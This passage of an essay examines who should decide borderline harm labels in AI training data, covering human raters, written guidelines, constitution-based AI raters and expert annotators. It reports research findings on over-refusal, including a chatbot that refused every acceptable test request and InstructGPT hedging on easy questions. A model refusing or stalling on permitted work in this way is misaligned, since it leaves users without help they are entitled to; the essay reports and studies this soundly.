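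After all this, two raters still agreed only about 73% of the time. If that figure refers to choices between two answers, a single rater must have gone against the team's majority in at least 16% of comparisons. The proportion could be as high as 27% if the team was evenly split whenever it disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues had only one rater judge most comparisons, to save money, so many of these minority choices would have gone into the training data. However, the raters were judging the overall quality of answers, and most of their disagreements probably had nothing to do with harm.

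The researchers had also told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers didn't test their explanation, but if it is right, a generally sensible policy can go wrong when a model extends it to new cases.

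Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming that the preferences of the researchers, the raters or OpenAI's customers were the right ones to use. They suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. They showed that a developer can use raters as proxies, but didn't defend the practice as the best way to settle borderline cases.

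Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to the raters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the company, raters saw a prompt and two answers, and chose the more helpful or the more harmless one. Anthropic collected the two kinds of judgement separately, and for harmlessness it asked the raters to write prompts likely to draw harmful answers from the model. The raters therefore helped decide both which difficult cases the dataset contained and how to label them.

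According to Coyne, Anthropic selected these workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It removed a few whose work was very poor but didn't filter workers by how often they agreed with anyone. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset that the company had checked more carefully. They wanted to evaluate training techniques and said they were not trying to define harmlessness. Even so, the workers had a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted their independent judgement. If Coyne is right, the staff had some influence on borderline cases in both projects.

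The two projects differ in too many ways for a comparison of their models to show which approach decides borderline cases better. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that more study was needed of how different instructions affect raters and the resulting model.

### What outsiders can check

Both papers are too old to show how OpenAI or Anthropic instructs raters in 2026. Coyne classifies developers' papers by the role they give raters, but those papers date from 2019 to 2022. In his 2026 survey, he finds that technical reports often justify their choices of raters, instructions and counting rules only partly, or not at all.

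Training data often comes without the policy used to create it. Buyl and colleagues examined Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Developers had used HH-RLHF to train more than 240 models by early 2025. Neither dataset has a complete list of the principles that guided its creation, although PKU-SafeRLHF names 19 categories of harm, such as white-collar crime.

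Some companies publish principles for their models, such as the constitution that Anthropic released for Claude, which Buyl and colleagues cite. But readers can't tell from a list of principles alone what a company told its human raters, which examples it showed them or how its staff answered their questions. Companies can also keep detailed rules private. Röttger and colleagues mention Facebook's 300-page guidelines for content moderators, which a whistleblower leaked to the press in 2021. The argument that people can inspect and criticise a written policy applies only if the developer publishes the document that raters actually use.

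### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger and colleagues call labelling prescriptive when raters apply a standard from the guideline and descriptive when they give their own opinions. A social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither method better in general, but they want dataset creators to choose one and say which they chose.

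In descriptive labelling, a split vote may be what the researcher wanted to find, although it may also come from carelessness. In prescriptive labelling, a split vote is a sign that someone has misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate, and the project's owners should find out which.

To test how much guidelines matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The second group received a detailed guideline, while the third received only a short definition.

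| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappa for personal opinions is low because one of the two labels was much more common than the other. Raters choosing labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time, so the 73.9% agreement rate is only slightly better than chance.

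Asking raters to apply criteria made no difference in the third group, where the criteria consisted of a short definition. The first and third groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, which suggests that raters with only a definition fell back on their own views. Many projects are similar to the third group, asking raters whether something is "harmful" and adding at most a sentence or two of explanation. A developer who does this may believe that raters are applying its policy to borderline cases when they are applying their own thresholds.

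The detailed guideline cut disagreement between pairs of raters from 26.1% to 6.3%. The number of borderline posts that remained is less clear. If the remaining disagreement came entirely from posts that split the 20 raters evenly, there would be about 24 such posts out of 200. The same average would result if a single rater dissented on each of about 126 posts, which would look more like occasional mistakes. The experiment measured only consistency, and a guideline that told raters to call every post containing a swear word hateful could also produce very high agreement.

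### Guidelines contain vague words too

The main objection to this view is that a written policy has to explain "harmful" in other words, which are usually vague as well. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, tells a language model acting as a judge of harm to consider whether an answer is "offensive or discriminatory", helps with "a dangerous or illegal act", or gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care". A person would also have difficulty applying these criteria. Someone who is unsure whether the joke in request 6 is harmful will probably be unsure whether it is offensive.

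The developer could then define "offensive" as "likely to humiliate someone". This narrows the question, because a joke that merely annoys Martin no longer counts. But raters will still disagree about whether laughter over his wrong figures would humiliate or only embarrass him, and any definition of "humiliate" will contain other words that have borderline cases.

A developer can stop the regress by basing its rule on something raters can count. For example, it could prohibit any joke about a colleague's work that more than five people will hear. Raters would rarely disagree about how to apply this rule, but it would get clear cases wrong. The chatbot would have to refuse to write an affectionate line about missed deadlines for a retirement party, but it could help someone viciously mock Martin's work in front of four colleagues. A rule that gets clear cases wrong isn't a precisification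 of "harmful", so a guideline has to trade precision against faithfulness to the word's ordinary meaning. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, although lawyers have strong reasons to make them precise.

Adding more principles doesn't necessarily help. Buyl and colleagues explain that a new principle may settle cases on which the existing ones gave no guidance, but is also likely to conflict with them in other cases. Making principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more cases that none of them cover.

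### Measuring raters' discretion

Buyl and colleagues use the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude that raters still have to judge which of a model's answers is better or safer. They compare it to the discretion of judges, who also apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw. But a judge gives reasons, and other courts can review the decision. A rater usually records only a choice between two answers, and a model trained on that choice may repeat it in millions of conversations.

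They propose three measures of how raters use this freedom. The first, arbitrariness, is how often a rater goes against the principles when the principles agree with one another. The human figures reported earlier are 28.9% for HH-RLHF and 14.4% for overall judgements in PKU-SafeRLHF. The PKU-SafeRLHF figure was 14.0% when raters judged only safety and 20.0% when they judged only helpfulness.

The second measure is supremacy, the share of conflicts between two principles in which the rater sides with a given one. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different answers in 100 comparisons and the rater takes the less harmful answer in 80, the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 0.8. Buyl and colleagues convert these shares into one priority score for each principle, as chess ratings summarise many games. The chance that a rater sides with principle c over principle d is σ(w(c)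 − w(d)), where w is the priority score and σ is the logistic function.

In HH-RLHF, human annotators gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, as expected, since the researchers used only the dataset's harmlessness portion. No principle took priority in every conflict. A model trained on the data would learn from this ranking even though nobody had published it as a policy.

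The third measure, discrepancy, is the share of pairs of principles that two such rankings put in opposite orders. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rankings for overall judgements and safety judgements disagreed on 32.1% of pairs. A developer can therefore change which principles take priority by changing the question it asks raters, even if it gives them no new principle.

The training process can also lose the raters' priorities. Reward models that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF ranked the principles much as the humans had, with discrepancies of 14.3% and 20.5%. The researchers then used these reward models to train two chatbots, based on Llama-3 and Mistral. The chatbots' discrepancies were 71.2% and 43.9%, slightly higher than before the training. If this is typical, a developer could have raters who follow its policy perfectly and still get a chatbot that doesn't. But the chatbots were small,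 and the researchers tested them by having them pick the better of two existing answers. A chatbot could do badly at this and still write acceptable answers of its own.

These results are weaker evidence about developers' policies than the word "arbitrary" suggests. The 21 principles came from a separate project on public input, and the raters had never agreed to follow them. PKU-SafeRLHF had more detailed harm categories and lower arbitrariness, as one would expect if guidelines work. But the two datasets also differ in prompts, answers and raters, so the categories may not be the reason for the lower arbitrariness. A fairer test would give raters a real guideline and measure how often they depart from it in cases it clearly settles.

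### Why a longer list may not be enough

Razeghi draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to explain why applying a principle takes extra judgement. Readers interpret a principle such as "avoid harm" using assumptions from their own language and culture. A rater whose colleagues tease each other all day may read the same guideline differently from one who has been bullied at work. Adding rules gives both raters more text to interpret, so Razeghi concludes that a longer list can't fully settle how to apply the principle.

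He also warns that the gap is hard to see afterwards. Someone has to make the extra judgement, whether in the instructions, a tie-breaking rule or vote counting, and the final label doesn't show who made it. A dataset can look as if it follows the published principles even though other decisions settled many of its labels.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that any guideline can be complete. But it doesn't show that most cases need much interpretation. Almost every reader of "avoid harm" will treat request 10 the same way, and Röttger's second group agreed on most posts. It also doesn't show that raters should make the extra judgement. Defenders of the view can reply that if the guideline doesn't settle request 6, the developer can settle it directly.

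### Examples, rulings and escalation

A developer can supplement its guideline with worked examples, rule on difficult cases as they arise and let raters escalate requests they can't decide. OpenAI used forms of all three. For a 2019 project that Coyne describes, its researchers made about 100 comparisons and gave them to raters, and InstructGPT's raters could ask about edge cases in the chat room. Röttger and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which the project's owners use disagreements to find gaps in the guideline and revise it.

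Rulings avoid part of the regress because they don't need a definition. In the series about Martin, the developer could declare request 5 acceptable and request 6 harmful. Since every request is crueller or more public than the one before, raters could work out the other eight labels from these two rulings.

Real requests vary in more than one way, so each ruling settles a smaller share of cases. Suppose the developer scores a joke's cruelty and the size of its audience separately from 1 to 10, which gives 100 possible combinations. A ruling that a joke scoring 5 on both scales is acceptable also covers every joke with lower scores, for a total of 25 combinations. A ruling that a joke scoring 6 on both is harmful covers another 25. The remaining 50 include a very cruel joke for one friend and a mild one for the whole company. With a third scale, perhaps for how vulnerable the colleague is,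 two similar rulings would cover only 250 of 1,000 combinations. Raters would find many of the others obvious, and further rulings would cover more, but somebody would still have to decide which earlier ruling a new case resembles most.

Escalation works only when raters notice that they need it. A rater with a low threshold may feel sure that request 5 is harmful and never ask. Escalation also takes up the researchers' time. InstructGPT's reward model learned from 33,207 prompts, and raters marked about 7% of its training prompts as sensitive. To decide all of these themselves, the researchers would have had to rank four to nine answers for each of about 2,300 prompts. That is manageable for one project, and Ouyang and colleagues said they kept their team small to make communication easier. It would be much harder with thousands of raters working in many languages.

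The experiment by Röttger and colleagues is the best evidence here that such measures can reduce the number of borderline cases, at least for a yes-or-no question about one kind of content. The effect may be smaller when raters have to weigh several qualities at once, as InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate suggests. Neither study checked whether the researchers would also have found the remaining disputed cases borderline. If so, escalation would replace the raters' uncertain judgement with the researchers' equally uncertain one. The developer could still have good reasons to decide, because it is answerable for the product and can apply the same ruling everywhere.

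But if the developer gives its rulings only in a private chat room, outsiders can't see where the line is or object to it. Buyl and colleagues, like Razeghi, want developers to record the reasons for discretionary decisions, as courts do. For request 6, the developer could publish a note explaining that the chatbot should decline because the joke would embarrass Martin in front of people he works with. Martin's colleagues might still think the decision was wrong, but they would know who made it and what reasoning to dispute.

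## The view that a model applying written principles should decide

Once a developer has ruled on request 6, somebody has to apply the ruling to every similar request in the training data. Human raters would have to remember it along with all the developer's other rulings. Another view is that the developer should give its principles and rulings to a language model and have this AI rater label the requests, so that people can concentrate on what the principles should require.

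### From a principle to a label

*Constitutional AI* made the method well known by training a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for harm. The researchers started with a chatbot that people had trained only to be helpful, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these, and a language model had written the rest. The chatbot answered each prompt, criticised its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote it. After four rounds of this, the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

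The next stage produced the labels. Suppose the prompt is request 6 and the new model has written both a joke and a refusal. An AI rater received the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked A and B. One of the principles asked for the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers then took the probabilities that the AI rater assigned to "A" and "B" as its reply and scaled them to add up to 1:

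label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the joke has a probability of 0.36 and the refusal 0.44, their labels are 0.45 and 0.55. The researchers used these soft labels, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, to train a reward model. The reward model then scored the chatbot's answers in further training, as in RLHF.

A label of 0.55 is a probability from a single AI rater, not the result of a vote. The researchers found such probabilities fairly accurate on comparisons for which they had chosen the right answers themselves. When the AI rater gave an answer 80%, that answer was right about 80% of the time. This shows that the probabilities predict the researchers' choices, but it leaves open what 0.55 means if request 6 has no right answer.

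When the AI rater wrote out its reasoning first, it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 1. The researchers got better results by limiting these labels to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. A near-certain refusal of request 10 would then get a label of 0.6, but so would a refusal of request 6 that the rater became confident in only by writing out its reasoning. The labels would no longer show which request was the clear case.

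### More detailed instructions

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model too much discretion. They worked at OpenAI and split its instructions into simple statements, such as that an answer contains an apology or criticises the person asking. A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer, and these probabilities changed the answer's reward:

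total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here r is the reward model's score for helpfulness, each φ is one of the grader's probabilities and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that answers ranked in the order their policy required. If the statement "criticises the person asking" has a weight of −2 and the grader gives it a 90% probability for a refusal, that refusal loses 1.8 points.

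The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to adjust the grader's instructions. The largest grader matched their labels 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%. The researchers then compared a chatbot trained this way with one trained on ratings from people who had labelled similar prompts for months.

| | Trained on human ratings | Trained with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without forbidden content | 100.0% | 97.3% |
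| Acceptable requests not refused | 84.7% | 97.0% |

The rules therefore gave a better balance but let through more forbidden content. An earlier chatbot trained on the human ratings had refused every acceptable request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of needless refusals rated low. The researchers fixed the data before training the chatbot shown in the table. Team members who knew OpenAI's policy well judged the final answers, so the comparison measures how closely each chatbot followed that policy. It can't show whether people or models are better judges of harm.

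The simple statements also don't settle the hardest part of a borderline case, which is whether the chatbot should refuse at all. A grader can easily tell whether a refusal of request 6 contains an apology, but whether to refuse depends on how the developer's policy classifies the request. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already decided that.

Later systems use the written policy more directly in the final decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a safety classifier that reads a developer's own policy each time it classifies something. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI based it on an internal tool trained on policy-labelling tasks that rewarded consistent judgements. OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that the method can be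 slow, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can perform better. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers developers ready-made policies for products that teenagers use.

Anthropic has replaced an earlier list of separate principles for its chatbot Claude with a broader constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, or pieces of words. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to create training data for future versions of Claude, including rankings of possible answers. The company accepts that specific rules make behaviour easier to predict and test, and it keeps some for very dangerous requests. For most other requests, it prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgement, because a rigid rule can work badly in a situation nobody foresaw. Under such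 a document, the model would use its judgement in a case like Request 6.

### The case for AI raters

AI ratings are much cheaper than human ones, and a developer can repeat them. Mu and colleagues found that some of their human raters favoured answers giving the number of a suicide hotline in the United States, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Correcting such a mistake usually means paying for new labels. Anthropic's researchers had a similar problem when they decided a chatbot should explain its refusals, because their earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive refusals. With an AI rater, a developer can change a sentence in the instructions and run the labelling again. If the developer decides that request 6 is acceptable when Martin has already joked about his own mistake, it can compare the old and new labels to see what else has changed.

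A model can also apply a definition too long for a person to remember. Berlin and Swanda (2026), of the technology company Cisco, argue in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that people given such definitions fall back on intuition. They wrote a separate constitution for each category of harm. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long and includes worked examples and rulings on earlier edge cases. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. Raters label what the user is trying to do separately from what the conversation contains, so a refused request for abuse can count as harmful in intent only.

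Berlin and Swanda tested the constitutions on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They compared three human raters with three models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, all working from the same documents. The figures give the number of conversations per 1,000 on which each trio failed to agree unanimously about intent:

| Category | Three humans | Three models |
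|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

They also found two common human errors in the 91 cases where most of the humans disagreed with most of the models. Raters treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so they did not also count a conversation filed under "financial harm" as non-violent crime. Raters also reacted to alarming wording without working through the definition, such as by marking a death threat as harassment when it had no identifiable target.

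For harassment, the difference between the trios is only two or three conversations. The difference for non-violent crime is large, about 118 conversations against 33, but much of it may come from a single issue. Berlin and Swanda mention about 100 requests similar to "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", which only one of their four human raters flagged, although the constitution lists piracy. If that rater was one of the three in the comparison, these requests would account for most of the human disagreement. They aren't borderline cases under the definition, because the other raters either misapplied an explicit rule or thought it was wrong.

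The models also judged one category at a time, which made their task easier by ruling out the first kind of error. A developer could ask people to do the same. Berlin and Swanda say they can't fully separate the benefit of applying a definition consistently from the benefit of having the whole text available. Their results are good evidence that models follow long written rules more uniformly than people do, but weaker evidence about cases that the rules leave open.

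### Whose judgement the label carries

Coyne describes Constitutional AI as a mixture of rater roles. The model is a proxy for the people who choose the principles, or for a representative body if one writes them instead. But the model uses its pre-training data to decide whether a principle covers a particular answer, so it also provides a kind of evidence about how people use the words. That evidence may reflect community standards, moral reasoning or both.

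One way to find out how much a document's writers have decided is to give it to different models and see where they disagree, since the text has not settled those cases. Berlin and Swanda did this with WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and adjusted the results to match how rare harmful content is in practice. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a conversation contained harassment in 47.2 cases per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.5 per 1,000 when given the full constitution. With the extra detail, the people who wrote the text made many decisions that had depended on the models' training.

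The models still had to make some decisions themselves. The three leading models continued to disagree in 191 cases across all categories and both kinds of label, and each typically relied on a different provision of the same constitution. Common sources of disagreement included roleplay involving real people and slurs quoted for educational reasons. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that a person could settle most of the cases only by first deciding how suspicious to be of the user. They had tried to fix this with an instruction about caution, under which the harassment constitution allows a flag only if all its requirements are "unambiguously present". But models interpreted the instruction differently, and it can be unclear whether a requirement is "unambiguously" present.

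The low overall rate of disagreement can also hide a lot of uncertainty about borderline cases. Berlin and Swanda report that the same model can label a borderline conversation differently on a second run with the same constitution. Suppose the label is effectively a coin toss for six conversations in every 1,000. Two runs would then disagree on only three per 1,000, but those three would be half of the hardest cases.

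It may be difficult to identify even who wrote a document. In Berlin and Swanda's process, a person gives directions, an AI system drafts the changes and the person accepts or rejects them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. The people whose writing and ratings trained the AI rater influenced it too, but nobody can trace its label on request 6 back to them, and they never agreed to decide such cases. If the written rules don't settle request 6, the label may not reflect any identifiable person's judgement of that request. The developer is still responsible for the label because it chose the document and the model.

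### Why agreement among models isn't enough

Three models may agree because they have all applied a rule correctly or because they have all learned the same mistake. Suppose each mislabels 10% of a set of clear cases. If their errors are independent, they all give the same answer with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, so they disagree on 270 cases per 1,000. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, but each is still wrong in 10% of cases, and taking a majority vote does not reduce that error rate.

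Models from different companies may still learn from much of the same public text, and their developers may reward similar habits. Berlin and Swanda therefore don't treat agreement between models of the same family as a sign that a definition is clear. They concede that models of the same generation may also share biases that their comparison wouldn't reveal. None of the studies described here measured how many errors the three models in the table share, so the size of this problem is unknown. Human raters can also share a mistake, particularly if their backgrounds are similar.

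An early version of the harassment constitution shows that a consistent rule can conflict with human judgment. It excluded political criticism of public figures, and on HarmBench it missed 65% of the conversations that humans had labeled as harassment. Most of the 26 missed conversations were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. All four human raters had marked 23 of the 26 as harassment. Models that applied this version perfectly would have agreed with one another but contradicted every rater. A later version still missed 48% of the harassment conversations.

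These figures don't prove that the constitution was wrong, because the raters may have ignored parts of it. Whether the models or the raters were mistaken depends on whether the constitution or ordinary judgement sets the standard. A single joke at a company dinner is not sustained, coordinated or threatening, so even request 10 might not meet the three requirements if they are read literally. If so, perfect agreement among the models would only show that they had all read the requirements literally.

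### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to more than the risk of error. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate readings and bypasses the ways people normally discuss and contest its meaning. They count vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, so the problem remains even where a detailed definition has fixed what "harmful" means. They accept that models often have to choose a single reading to be useful, and object to choices that lead to particular harms.

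For training labels, the most direct harm is that borderline cases can no longer be told apart from clear ones. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that. Similarly, a label of "harmful" on request 6 doesn't show that it was harder to decide than request 10.

The label may also make a value judgement look like the neutral application of a rule, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call normative smuggling. If later researchers use the labels as the correct answers in a benchmark, new models will score well by repeating the first model's interpretation. Other reasonable interpretations could disappear from training data if most developers use similar AI raters.

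The two sides draw different conclusions when models disagree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues in which a panel of models applied principles written by Anthropic and disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues proposed clearer rules or more uniform ways of interpreting them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the disagreement shows the principle leaves a moral choice to whoever applies it. They would be more worried if every model had agreed, because this would suggest that only one reading was possible. Berlin and Swanda treat a disagreement between models as a gap in the definition and write a ruling to close it.

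Rulings are the better response when a developer has to act and is willing to defend its choice. But revising a document until models agree favors wording that models interpret the same way, and people may interpret it differently. To find out whether a ruling reflects any wider view, a developer would have to ask people who didn't write it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could train models to recognise more than one reading, and sometimes reward them for expressing doubt or declining to choose. An AI rater could compare a new request with examples that people have already decided. They also take a proposal from Wilner, in which the model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system marks the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy.

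The paraphrase test would catch request 6 if the model's answer depended on the wording, but not if the model rejected every version while people were evenly divided. The test could also create a lot of work. The highest rate of disagreement among leading models on WildChat was roughly 3 in 1,000. At that rate, people would have to review about 550 of Constitutional AI's 182,831 comparisons. At the models' HarmBench rate for non-violent crime, they would have to review about 15,400. The higher figure may be closer, because Constitutional AI and HarmBench both largely use prompts chosen to be harmful.

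### Does every label close a question?

Defenders of AI raters can reply that any label settles on one answer, whether a person or a model assigns it. A contractor who marks request 6 "harmful" also chooses one reading and leaves no record of the others. The chatbot must eventually either write the joke or decline.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions routinely settle what unclear terms mean, but see three differences when a model does so. People consult the same few models about a vast range of questions, they tend to take a model's answer as final, and a model has no recognisable procedure through which others can challenge its decision. These differences are clearest when a model is compared with a court, and weaker when it is compared with contractors, whose ratings also spread through a trained model's answers and rarely come with reasons. Berlin and Swanda's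 AI raters had to state their main evidence in a short note with each label, which gives a reviewer more to examine than a vote alone.

A single AI rater's judgements do vary less than those of a large group of people. When many people from pool A each label a few requests like number 5, their labels preserve the pool's split. If one model with a steady threshold of 5.5 labels them all, every label will be "safe", and every label on requests like number 6 will be "harmful". The boundary between safe and harmful becomes sharper, but the labels no longer show the disagreement, just as if the developer had hired one person to label everything. Soft labels from an AI rater would help only if the model were uncertain about the cases that divide people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that models can confidently label a text as offensive or inoffensive even when human raters sharply disagree.

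The defenders are therefore right that somebody must eventually draw a line, but it doesn't follow that an AI rater should draw it during labelling. A developer can keep the disagreement in its data and choose a cut-off later, or write a ruling and have a model apply it. Either way, people can object to the decision only if they can read it. Berlin and Swanda did not publish their constitutions, because the detailed descriptions and examples that help models apply them could also help someone cause harm.

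## The view that experts and people with direct knowledge should decide

A rater who misunderstands a text will misapply even a detailed written policy. During the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, someone posted an Amharic message that translates as "Clean the cockroaches". allAfrica's *Ethiopia*, a news report on research into such posts, explains that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly described Tigrayans as cockroaches. A rater who doesn't know this may read the message as a remark about pest control and miss the call for violence against Tigrayans.

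Examples like this support another view of who should settle borderline cases. Its defenders argue that developers should ask the people who are better placed to tell whether a text harms someone, because that is partly a matter of fact. In Coyne's terms, these raters provide evidence.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Professionals learn about harm through training and practice. A psychiatrist, for example, may know that a reassuring answer can lead someone to put off treatment for years. Familiarity with a dialect, a place or a conflict helps a rater recognise a slur or a threat. People also learn about harm by being its target.

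All three could affect the label on request 6, the joke about Martin's wrong figures. An occupational psychologist might know how public ridicule tends to affect someone who has recently had a breakdown. A colleague might know that Martin's manager brings up "the figures" whenever he wants to humiliate him. Someone whose own mistakes became a running joke at work might notice that the word "again" turns a joke about one error into a joke about Martin's competence.

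The case for listening to targets of harm draws on standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed from the 1970s onwards, partly from Marxist ideas. They argue that people's position in society affects what they need and have the chance to learn. An employee who depends on a bad-tempered manager has to learn to tell his jokes from his warnings, but the manager can do his job without noticing the difference. Similarly, people who are often insulted learn to recognise coded insults that others overlook. When they call a remark an attack and outsiders call it harmless, they may have seen a pattern that the outsiders missed, and outvoting them discards this evidence.

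Standpoint theorists usually add that nobody gets this knowledge automatically. People have to work out, often with others in the same position, how their experiences are connected.

The argument is about who judges harm more accurately. People sometimes combine it with the claim that those who bear a risk have a right to decide about it, even if they judge harm no better than anyone else. The accuracy argument needs evidence that targets are better at telling attacks from harmless remarks. A higher rate of flagging isn't enough, because a rater could catch every attack by flagging everything.

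### Seven experts on the Tigray war

In *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, Ali (2026) describes a study that tested how such knowledge affects labels. Ali and colleagues at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and several universities presented it at the 2025 CHI conference as *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*. Seven activists, journalists and former moderators, who spoke Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English, spent four months labelling 340 posts about the war from a collection of 5.5 million. The researchers based the labelling instructions on the policies of the social network X, according to Iyer (2025) in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*.

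The experts at first disagreed 71% of the time. After five meetings to discuss their disagreements, the rate was 40%.

Some of the disagreements came from gaps in what the raters knew. One rater who had been in Tigray during the wartime blackout didn't understand "Clean the cockroaches". Another, who lived abroad and had been archiving harmful posts throughout the war, recognised its meaning quickly. The researchers found that even people with the right language and culture missed harmful posts if they hadn't spent enough time on the platforms. This supports the standpoint theorists' warning that nobody gets such knowledge automatically. A developer that recruited raters only by where they came from could have hired the first rater and turned down the second.

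Raters also disagreed about the meaning of a single word. "Woyane" means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but Eritreans use it for a political party, the Tigray People's Liberation Front. During the war, the Ethiopian government and its allies often used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to that party. Ali points out that a platform may protect an ethnic group more strongly than a party, so a post's label can depend on which meaning the rater knows. The raters discovered the difference only when they discussed why they had labelled a post differently.

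No single background was enough. Iyer reports that journalists were better at spotting misinformation and activists at spotting slurs against particular communities. Ali groups the useful knowledge and skills into eight categories, including teamwork.

The study also found that 51% of the labels the experts reached through discussion differed from those a majority vote would have produced. A vote works badly when only one or two raters in seven know what a phrase means, because the others will outvote them. The researchers also interviewed 15 commercial moderators, whose employer settled disagreements by majority vote. The larger ethnic or gender group consistently won these votes, whether or not it was right.

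The 51% figure shows that discussion changed many labels, but not that it improved them. In some cases one rater persuaded all the others, and she may have done so because she knew more or because she was more confident. For "Clean the cockroaches", anyone can check how the government and its allies used the word. But the raters also struggled to agree on whether some posts were dehumanising, and a rater who knows the history of every word in a post can still be unsure about that.

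### Raters working outside their expertise

Companies haven't always matched raters to subjects they understand. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that TechCrunch had seen new guidance for contractors who rated Google's Gemini chatbot. Earlier guidance had told them to skip tasks for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. The new guidance reportedly said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

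Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* recounts that Google gave a similar answer in 2025, when a rater told the Guardian she had been working under time pressure on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. These reports are not evidence of how Google labels safety data in 2026. But rating only the parts one understands is a poor way to find harm, because an answer about chemotherapy can be dangerous even if it is clear and polite.

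### Expertise as reliability

One reason to send questions to experts is that they make fewer mistakes. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, put this idea into the formula that developers use for comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the true quality of an answer and b is the rater's reliability on the question. Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B. A rater with b = 0 chooses at random, one with b = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time, and one with b = 3 picks it 95% of the time. The researchers simulated four raters who were each reliable on different questions. Always asking the rater who was most reliable on the question raised a program's average score on a walking task from 259 to 890.

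In this model, every rater has the same r. Experts differ from other people only in how consistently they detect it, so a panel of very good experts would nearly always agree. But if each expert has a different r, more reliable experts will disagree more consistently.

The second possibility seems closer to what happens when professionals moderate discussions. For *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced moderators and a larger group of trained crowdworkers whether 225 online comments needed a moderator to step in. The experts generally flagged fewer than 30% of the comments, while some crowdworkers flagged up to 90%. Experienced moderators seem to have a higher threshold for intervening, perhaps because they have seen interventions go wrong.

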